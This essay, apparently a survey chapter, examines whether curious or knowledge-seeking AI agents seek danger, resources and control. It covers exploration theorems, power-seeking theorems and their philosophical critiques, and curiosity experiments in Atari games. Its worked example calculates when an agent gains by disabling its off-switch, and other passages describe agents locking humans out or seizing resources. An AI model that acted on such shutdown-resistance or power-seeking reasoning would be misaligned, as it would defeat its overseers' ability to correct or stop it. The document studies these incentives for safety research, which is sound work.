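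The argument works only if the agent has something to gain from exploring, so Cohen and colleagues make the No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent's value in the real world eventually stays below some fixed level less than 1. An agent whose rewards were already nearly perfect would have nothing to gain from the pond. The assumption allows perfect rewards, even infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the future that the agent cares about. Operators could decide to give an agent nearly perfect rewards forever. If the agent recognised this, it could stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues say would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also report that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without the assumption, so it matters less than it seems to.

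An agent can keep trying bad plans forever and still act optimally in the limit. Lattimore and Hutter found that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, and that no such agent exists even for deterministic computable worlds. But Kim and Lee (2026) note in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that this result covers deterministic policies, including AIXI's. A randomising agent can get around it by exploring at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. The expected loss from exploring then shrinks to zero, while the number of explorations still grows without limit, reaching about 14 by the millionth step.

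This simple schedule would not meet the strong standard, though. If an opportunity came up only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent would explore it only once on average, however long it ran. Inq, the agent in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, meets the standard by tying its chance of exploring to how much it expects to learn.

### From trying everything to destruction

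An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps coming up from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The agent doesn't have to want the event or know about the plan. By the lemma, it will carry out the plan infinitely many times anyway, and the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most

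$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \to 0$$

If each drink from the pond has a 1 percent chance of killing the agent, half of all such agents die within 69 drinks. About 37 percent survive 100 drinks, and about 0.7 percent survive 500. This reasoning leads to the theorem that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

This argument works only if the probability of dying stays fixed. Suppose the pond gets cleaner, so that the first drink is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. Half the agents then survive forever, however much they drink. The event "the agent dies from the pond" is now inaccessible in the theorem's sense, because no fixed $\varepsilon$ works any more.

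Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction has become inaccessible. They admit that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would lose a great deal else, noting that mental hospitals are wary even of pens. This argument is an interpretation and not part of the proof. An agent could also meet the definition because its surroundings had become perfectly safe, and it might then work better than before. But the definition is strict enough that a robot that could still climb the fence around a hazard, with any fixed chance of dying as a result, would not be incapacitated.

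The paper also leaves "destroyed" undefined on purpose. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Neither definition quite fits an agent that has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. The proof doesn't need a definition because it works for *any* event. For example, an agent that explores everything will either flood a town or lose the ability to, and the same is true of curing a disease. This makes the theorem broader than the results about knowledge-seekers and traps.

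The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the dangerous situation stops coming up *regularly*, meaning in a positive fraction of all steps. A weakly optimal agent could therefore survive a danger that kept recurring, but only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal because it can decide that a possible paradise is too unlikely to be worth checking. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller Bayesian agent that has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the button always giving 0 and 1/4 to it already giving 1, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much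 as the one before.

If the agent never tries the uncertain button, its value is 0.5. If it tries the button once at the start and keeps pressing it only if it pays, its value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

So the best policy for this agent includes some exploration. Now suppose that it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the button will ever work falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most

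$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe button. The agent therefore stops exploring for good. Step 100 is a conservative choice, since the same arithmetic already favours stopping after a failure at step 9.

If the button starts working at step 150, the agent will never find out, and it will keep earning half of what it could have. An asymptotically optimal agent would find out because it never stops exploring, but for the same reason it would keep drinking from the pond. In the example, a failed try loses only half a unit of reward. The case for stopping is stronger where exploring can be fatal, and Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's behaviour seems reasonable in light of their theorem.

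*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI, unlike agents with exploration bonuses, explores only where it expects exploring to be useful and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

Bayesian agents are not necessarily safe, because how much they explore depends on their prior, the beliefs they start with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's failure to become optimal as a problem of badly chosen priors and suggests adding exploration, which by Cohen and colleagues' theorem would bring the danger back. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the prior also determines whether AIXI avoids traps or gets steered into them. A reader of Cohen's forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered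 that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Even a reckless agent can be Bayes-optimal if its prior is optimistic enough.

### What the theorem means for curious agents

The theorem concerns a performance guarantee, not a curiosity reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have the guarantee in its strong or weak form. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by looking for information gain. The third uses Thompson sampling, so it acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis about the world were true. It has no intrinsic reward. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated because they explore so thoroughly, regardless of what makes them explore.

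The theorem doesn't directly apply to the pure knowledge-seeker either, even though Orseau proved that agent strongly asymptotically optimal by its own standard. The lemma requires a world where one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn, so no world can keep giving it information at a steady rate.

The theorem also sets no time scale. If an attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the agent, and the agent makes one attempt a day, half of all agents will still be running after 1.9 million years. The lemma also allows attempts to become increasingly rare. If the $n$th attempt came at step $2^n$, the 69 drinks that kill half the agents would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ steps. So "with probability 1" is compatible with a risk that no operator would ever notice and with one that destroys most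 agents in a week.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable, so no program that anyone could run satisfies the theorem's premise exactly. Practical agents also don't need asymptotic optimality. A warehouse robot has to be good at moving boxes in warehouses, and its owners won't mind if it never rules out the possibility that driving off the loading dock enough times would eventually earn a very high reward.

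Approximations of these agents can still behave like the originals. Cohen and colleagues ran versions of BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. These agents explored until they fell in. The experiment shows that the problem can appear quickly, but only when traps are very dense and agents begin by considering a trap as likely as an empty cell. A mentor-guided agent from the same paper avoided the traps by leaving exploration to a mentor who knew where they were.

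A reader of Cohen's post objected that the theorem concerns an agent that must do well in every possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know the laws won't change, the reader argued, so they can do well without exploring exhaustively. Cohen replied that one can only be "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The objection is right about the proof, because the lemma no longer follows if the designer excludes contrived worlds like the pond world where the fourth drink brings paradise. The underlying problem remains, as Cohen says, since a drug or a reactor design can be both promising and dangerous even if the laws of physics never change. But this is an argument about trade-offs under uncertainty, and it doesn't establish the near-certain doom that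 the theorem does.

The paper illustrates this with a story about one of its authors, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out enormously. Never trying was sensible, but it meant that he was not asymptotically optimal.

### Whether researchers may assume that there are no traps

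Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers usually make this assumption partly because an agent that jumps into a trap counts as optimal afterwards. Without traps, every policy can reach the same histories, and it means more for an agent to be optimal from its current position.

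Cohen and colleagues accept that their theorem in one sense justifies assuming that every mistake is reversible, since it shows how bleak an agent's prospects are without that assumption. They also grant that the assumption has led to useful designs, but they object that it hides the failures that matter most. An algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different shape, but one designed for a world where every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically where some are not.

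Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give an example with the same 1 percent risk as the pond. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so a designer who compares single trips will prefer the direct route. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

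Many results hold without the full assumption. Baumann and colleagues explain that an agent can do well in the long run even if some policies would keep it in a bad region, as long as it can get from any state to where the best policy would take it. This weaker condition covers a robot that gets stuck in a corner for an hour, but not one that has been destroyed.

Designers can also make the assumption true by building the environment themselves. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents try to keep a child's world nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory.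 The assumption is therefore harmless for an agent that explores only in a simulator and then stops learning, and most dangerous for one that keeps exploring after deployment.

### Later results

Kim and Lee have since designed a universal agent, AIQI, that never stops exploring. At every step it picks a random action with a fixed probability, and they prove that, under certain conditions, its value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible. They study its performance, but the argument about the pond applies to it almost unchanged. If it explores 1 percent of the time and has four actions, it will take any given action at least once in 400 steps on average, and carry out any given three-step plan at least once in 64 million opportunities. It will therefore try every short fatal plan that stays available, however good its life already is, so the argument doesn't require the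 No Heaven Assumption.

However, a standard that allows a fixed margin below the best possible value lets an agent stop exploring once it is doing well enough, although AIQI doesn't use this freedom. An agent that only has to come within 0.2 of the best possible value, and already has a value of 0.85, meets its standard even if the next drink would bring paradise, so the lemma gives it no reason to drink. The theorem therefore depends on how strict a standard the designer sets.

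Plaut and colleagues replace asymptotic optimality with a standard based on regret relative to a mentor. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", where one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it can't guarantee a good outcome by itself. They let it ask a mentor for help and assume that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average regret and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. An agent in Hell can be asymptotically optimal by acting as well as possible there, but that doesn't satisfy the new standard, which compares it with a mentor who started from the same place. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that even with a mentor, the agent needs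 some assumption like the one about similar situations, because otherwise it would have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible.

Ebtekar and Cohen keep the very general worlds of the original theorem but give up asymptotic optimality. Their agent never starts exploring on its own and leaves that to trusted mentors. They prove that, with a suitable setting, the agent will not cause any event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. This is nearly the reverse of the 2020 theorem, in which the agent eventually causes every event that stays within reach. The restriction applies to good events as well as disasters, so if no mentor can achieve something, the agent may never achieve it either.

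## Whether wanting knowledge leads to wanting resources and control

Unlike falling into a trap, hoarding telescopes or guarding a power cable to make later discoveries requires planning. The usual argument that a planning agent would do such things begins with a chess robot and doesn't mention curiosity.

### From chess robots to knowledge-seekers

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It could also protect itself by making copies of itself and spreading them out.

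Omohundro expected advanced AI systems of any design to show the same tendencies as the chess robot. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, refined Omohundro's argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that nearly every capable agent would have reason to pursue self-preservation, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The list fits a knowledge-seeker well. To learn what lies under the ice of a distant moon, an agent needs a probe and the energy to send it. It also has to be running when the results arrive and still care about them.

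The argument is stronger for knowledge than for chess, because an agent that seeks knowledge keeps gaining from study until it runs out of things to learn. In the standard model, information is worth only as much as it improves the agent's decisions, but Bostrom points out that this assumes the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. His example of an agent with limited use for thinking is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. A chess robot can likewise stop studying once more study wouldn't improve its play.

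The resources a knowledge-seeker would gather depend on its computing power. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that only wants to calculate decimals of pi, and argues that it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall Marvin Minsky's similar speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Neither goal would interest the ideal knowledge-seekers that Orseau and his colleagues studied, though both sound like curiosity. An agent with unlimited computing power already knows every digit of pi, but it would want instruments because only observation can tell it which world it is in. An agent with limited computing power would want both instruments and computers.

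Benson-Tilsen and Soares also offer a formal model. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent can take resources from one region to use in another. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take the region's resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. By the same reasoning, a curious agent that found a forest interesting would still cut it down once the timber could be used to get something more interesting. But the agent in the model knows in advance how every region will respond to its actions, so it has nothing to find out. The model describes an agent that wants to arrange the world, so it applies to curiosity only by analogy.

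Bostrom adds qualifications that also apply to curious agents. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that those rivals have already taken everything.

### An off-switch and a stock of unread bits

A small calculation, which doesn't model any real system, illustrates when curiosity gives an agent reason to disable its off-switch. An agent reads one unknown bit per step and has $n$ bits left to read. After each step, its operator switches it off for good with probability 0.1. The agent values a bit learned later as much as a bit learned now. It can spend one step disabling the switch instead of reading, but the operator may still switch it off after that step.

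If it leaves the switch alone, it reads the first bit for certain, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81 and so on, which adds up to

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1} = \frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

If it disables the switch, it survives the dangerous step with probability 0.9 and then reads everything, for an expected total of $0.9n$.

| Bits left to read | Expected bits if it leaves the switch alone | Expected bits if it disables the switch |
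|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 9.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 90.00 |

Disabling the switch puts the first bit at risk, makes no difference to the second, and makes the agent more likely to reach the third and later bits. With three bits left, the agent narrowly prefers to leave the switch alone, and with four it prefers to disable it. The incentive to resist shutdown therefore depends on how much the agent has left to learn. It has little reason to resist when it has nearly finished learning about its world, but with a hundred bits left it can expect to learn nine times as much by resisting.

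If the chance of shutdown falls to 1 percent per step, the agent still does better by disabling the switch when it has four or more bits left to learn. With four bits left, however, it gains only 0.02 bits by doing so instead of 0.16, so even a slight obstacle would remove the incentive. At the original chance of shutdown, the threshold rises to thirteen bits if disabling the switch takes five steps. Discounting future steps heavily can remove the incentive altogether. At the same chance of shutdown, an agent that values each step half as much as the one before expects 1.8 discounted bits if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 if it disables it, even with an endless supply of bits.

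The speed of learning matters as much as the amount. If the agent could read all $n$ bits in a single step, it would get $n$ by leaving the switch alone and $0.9n$ by disabling it first, so it would have no reason to resist, however large $n$ was. Letting a curious agent learn quickly would therefore give it less reason to disable the switch.

The example also assumes that only the agent's own discoveries count. Information gain works this way because it measures changes in the agent's own beliefs. An agent that wanted something to become known, no matter by whom, could leave its notes to a successor and accept being switched off. If the operator only paused the agent and later restarted it with its memory intact, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards would lose nothing.

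### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to state the informal argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which the world has a finite number of states and the agent's actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function assigns a fixed number to each state, and the agent acts optimally, which means it collects as much reward as the environment allows.

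They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value the agent can get from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and it averages over many possible reward functions. If every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can instead choose between two states to settle in, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws.

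Turner and colleagues' main results come from swapping rewards between states. In a world where the agent can end up in one of three places (off, the kitchen or the garden), there are six ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2 and 3, and "off" gets the 3 in only two. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward stays on. They prove a general version. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as the second. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. In their Pac-Man example, a player who runs into a ghost has one future left, while a player who stays alive has thousands, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

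In this framework, the definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment where one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second route is optimal two-thirds of the time. The more powerful state offers an extra destination, but it is a detour on the way to the others.

The theorems don't directly cover curiosity, because their reward functions depend only on the current state. Under such a function, a kitchen gives the same reward on every visit, while a count-based curiosity bonus shrinks with each visit. The standard fix is to include the agent's record of past observations in the state, so that "in the kitchen for the first time" and "in the kitchen for the tenth time" become different states with different rewards. The theorems assume a finite number of states, so they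 can apply to this version if the agent runs for a limited number of steps. Without a limit, there are infinitely many possible records.

This remedy extends the theorems to history-dependent rewards but makes them less informative about any particular reward. "Most reward functions" now means most ways of assigning numbers to records, and nearly all of these are bizarre, such as one that rewards having entered the kitchen exactly three times. Even if most of them give an agent an incentive to stay on, curiosity may not. For a known reward, it is easier to calculate the incentive directly, as in the off-switch example. The theorems are most useful when we don't know what the agent will pursue, and Turner and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation as one reason for this uncertainty.

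They also warn that most real tasks are only partially observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tries to address part of this problem by extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also reports that Turner, lead author of the original theorems, has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

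### Philosophers' objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. He grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

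This objection works well for a system that has a curiosity bonus and many other concerns. It works less well for a pure knowledge-seeker, which by definition has no other concerns to hold it back. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies. The agent in the off-switch example resists shutdown to gain a fraction of a bit, and nothing in the example suggests that it would take over a country to gain another. That would depend on how much it could learn from the takeover and what it would have to give up.

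Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting itself. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. It maximises its own values, even though many rearrangements of them would favour staying on. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements instead, and showing that requires a separate argument about designers and training.

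In his second example, a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twenty places to settle and the outside world has two, the best reward falls in Dreamland in 20 out of 22 random assignments. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would enter and stay, so the threat would have an easy fix. A sensible agent might instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the count doesn't reflect how the agent evaluates states, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support too.

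I think the Dreamland objection works against the theorems, but it barely weakens the argument that curious agents would seek resources and control. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids shutdown because it learns nothing while off, however many "on" states there are. It would reject a Dreamland of sheep for the same reason. It might enter one with an inexhaustible library, so a designer could still use the idea but would have to supply something worth learning.

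Thorstad also objects that these arguments treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. This objection applies less strongly to the argument about knowledge-seeking agents. Such an agent would probably understand morality very well, since human moral beliefs are part of the world it studies, but understanding those beliefs would not give it a reason to act on them unless its designers had added one.

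Other philosophers take positions between Bostrom's and Thorstad's. According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work supports only a few general tendencies: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people may close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

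Knowing that an agent wants knowledge makes it easier to rank the resources it might seek. A radio telescope and an army may not be comparable as sources of power in general, but an agent curious about astronomy would choose the telescope. This makes predictions about what the agent will seek more definite and often less alarming. They are still alarming when people need the resources that help the agent learn, or when people block its access to its instruments.

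### Control as the reward and control as a means

Empowerment doesn't need this argument because it measures control directly. A panel of eight buttons, each of which lights its own lamp, shows how it differs from information gain. An agent that knows the wiring can choose among eight distinguishable outcomes, so the panel gives it $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment at every step, but no information gain, because the agent can already predict which lamp each button will light.

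If the agent doesn't know the wiring, there are 40,320 ways to match the eight buttons to the eight lamps, and finding the right one gives it about 15.3 bits of information. Seven presses are enough, since the last button follows by elimination. Once the agent knows the wiring, losing the panel takes away 3 bits per step if it seeks empowerment, but nothing if it seeks information gain, unless the lamps light up rooms it hasn't seen. A window onto a river gives the agent no empowerment because it can't affect the river, though it may learn a great deal by watching.

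Other people also affect the two agents differently. Suppose a person at the same panel overrides half of the agent's presses with a button chosen at random. The agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 0.8 because its presses now have much less influence on which lamp lights, so it would gain by locking the person out. An information-seeker that already knows the wiring doesn't have this reason to lock the person out, and it might learn something by watching which buttons people press.

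The off-switch example shows the same contrast over time. Each bit the information-seeker reads reduces $n$, and with it the agent's reason to resist shutdown. The empowerment-seeker gets the same reward from the panel on its thousandth step as on its first, so its reason to resist doesn't weaken as long as it expects to keep running.

Empowerment is also only one of several measures of control. Turner and colleagues note that calculating it requires fixing how many steps to look ahead, and they give an environment where the score depends on whether that number is odd or even. An empowerment-seeker's behaviour may therefore depend on a setting that its designer picked for convenience.

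The danger depends mainly on whose control the agent maximises. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which an agent that minimises a human player's empowerment becomes an adversary, and others in which an agent that maximises it becomes helpful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds on the second idea with an objective that fairly combines the power of many people. This objective is meant to lead the agent to accept correction without a separate rule. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* replaces the usual formula for empowerment with a measure of the range of goals a person can attain. None of this work makes an agent safe if it seeks empowerment for itself.

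An agent that seeks only information can still gain power. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find by chance. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the world gets 0.5 on average. Once it has learned how to reach three of the states, it can expect 0.75, and once it can reach all five, about 0.83. Its surroundings haven't changed, but it can now achieve more of whatever anyone might want from it. Assessments of a curious agent's power should therefore consider what it has learned as well as what it has collected.

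### An alarm that many curious agents don't check

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) separates knowledge from control most clearly in a toy environment. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. Inspecting tells it whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off for good, while playing keeps the display on but leaves that question unanswered. In either case, the agent sees whether the alarm is ringing.

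The display shows a digit that the agent picks with its buttons and a colour that the machine picks by a fair coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it can't learn anything from the display.

Viteri and colleagues judge a way of acting by whether its results could be used to reconstruct the results of any other. An agent that inspected the machine can reconstruct the results of playing by inventing display readings from the known rule and copying in the alarm readings it saw. An agent that played can't reconstruct the inspection result, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. In the worst case the agent's guess is no better than a coin toss, so inspecting is strictly better. They then work out what agents would do if they maximised various intrinsic rewards perfectly.

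A count-based bonus rewards playing more than inspecting because the display keeps producing varied readings, while an agent that has inspected sees almost only zeros. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. A rough calculation with their formula gives a total bonus over 100 steps of about 30 for playing and about 20 for inspecting.

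An agent rewarded for surprise also chooses to play rather than inspect. At startup, both actions produce one of four equally likely readings, so the answer to the only open question is as surprising as random noise. After that, the coin toss behind the colour adds one more bit of surprise every time the display updates. This is the old problem of an agent watching television static, except that here the agent gives up a real answer to keep watching.

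The empowerment-seeker plays for a different reason. Controlling the digit is worth one bit at each display update, and after an inspection the agent would control nothing. The most it can average in the long run is half a bit per step, and only if it never inspects.

An agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine if it plans over any finite number of steps or discounts the future at all. The exception is an agent that adds up information over an endless future without discounting. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first possible moment, 1/8 at the second and so on. Inspecting and playing then both yield a total of two bits, because an agent that plays gains certainty gradually as the silence continues, so an infinitely patient agent has no reason to prefer getting the answer now.

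Small changes in how a designer measures learning can also change which option an agent prefers. In their second example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is information gain, it is four bits for the first option and three for the second. If the reward is instead how far the agent's beliefs move, measured by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities, it is 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second. An agent with this second reward would choose to learn less, because learning the bits one at a time gives a higher total.

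Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability at the start, total information gain always ranks a strictly more informative way of acting above a less informative one. They design a score that works without this restriction, but no program can calculate it in general. In tests, a simplified version led to smaller errors than a standard measure of learning on 18 of 22 small sets of worlds. They also report no wins on an earlier benchmark that they had specified in advance.

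The failures are less severe in practice than the worst case suggests. With the stated probabilities, an agent that plays and sees ten silent alarm readings can be 99.9 percent sure that the alarm will never ring, so just by watching it learns nearly all the information it skipped. The results also apply to perfect maximisers, and training might produce an agent that inspects anyway. Outsiders have had little time to check the paper, whose authors disclose that AI assistants contributed to the proofs.

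Still, the example refutes the general claim that curious agents seek the truth. Agents that maximise count-based novelty, surprise or empowerment would all pass up a freely available, correct answer to the only question in their world. Maximising information gain is much closer to a desire for truth, but designers of large systems can usually only approximate it. Many practical systems use counts or prediction errors instead because they are easier to compute.

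The alarm environment is also relevant to Hayashi and Takahashi's argument that the drive to reduce uncertainty leads directly to power-seeking, because wanting information and wanting control lead to opposite choices there. An agent that wants information gives up the display to get the answer, while one that wants control keeps the display. A knowledge-seeker will seek control when control helps it learn, which may be often in the real world, but it will also give up control when learning something requires it.

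## Experiments on survival and danger-seeking in curious game-playing agents

The arguments about alarms and off-switches concern agents that maximise their reward perfectly. Agents trained on video games are far from perfect, but the same agent can die thousands of times in a game, so researchers can see whether curiosity alone teaches it to stay alive. Some of these agents avoid death without any reward for survival, while others keep interacting with things that could kill them.

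### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents' reward was the prediction-error reward that Pathak and colleagues had used. The researchers used the game score only to judge how well the agents played.

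Results depended on how the agent condensed each frame into features. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Random features come from a fixed random network like the one in random network distillation. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took between two successive frames, so they tend to capture things the agent can immediately control.

The curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70 percent when they used random features. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures, about 71 and 67 percent, for most of the training period. The scores are averages over three runs, but random play is an easy baseline to beat.

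In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Burda and colleagues suggest that a curious agent does well there because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, and the agent scores points as a by-product. They think this happens in many games because designers reward progress with new sights. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

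In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because the agents explored inefficiently. In some games the agent seemed to minimise its score. A curious agent therefore plays well only in games where seeking novelty also raises the score.

Curiosity can also hinder an agent, as an experiment in a nine-room maze showed. The agent got a reward for reaching the last room, in addition to its curiosity reward. Agents with the curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal. When the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some runs still reached the goal consistently in the end. Theorists had predicted this attraction to noise.

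### Why the agents stayed alive

A game normally signals the end of an episode to the training algorithm, which then counts no reward after that point. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can reveal the task. An agent that gets +1 for every step it is alive will learn to prolong the game, which in Breakout is enough for a high score. An agent with negative rewards will try to end the game as fast as it can. The curious agents were rewarded for prediction error, which is never negative, so the signal would have given all of them a reason to survive, whatever they were curious about.

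Without a signal that the game has ended, game over only changes the screen to the opening scene, and the agent keeps collecting reward. The researchers write that death is then "to be avoided only if it is boring". They found that the agents did avoid dying, and explain that death returned an agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, for example, running out of lives restores the same wall of bricks.

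The explanation is plausible, but Burda and colleagues did not test it or report how often the agents died. The closest measure they report is average episode length, which they plot for eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Episodes can also get longer for reasons unrelated to avoiding death. In ordinary Pong, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, and they conclude that the agent was maximising the number of bounces instead of trying to win.

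In two-player Pong, one curious agent controlled both paddles, so neither side had a built-in opponent or a reason to win. The rallies grew longer until they broke the software, which began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The measured episode lengths show that curiosity can keep a game going with no reward for doing so, but not whether the agent prolonged the rallies because it found them interesting or because it found the restart dull.

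### Dancing with skulls

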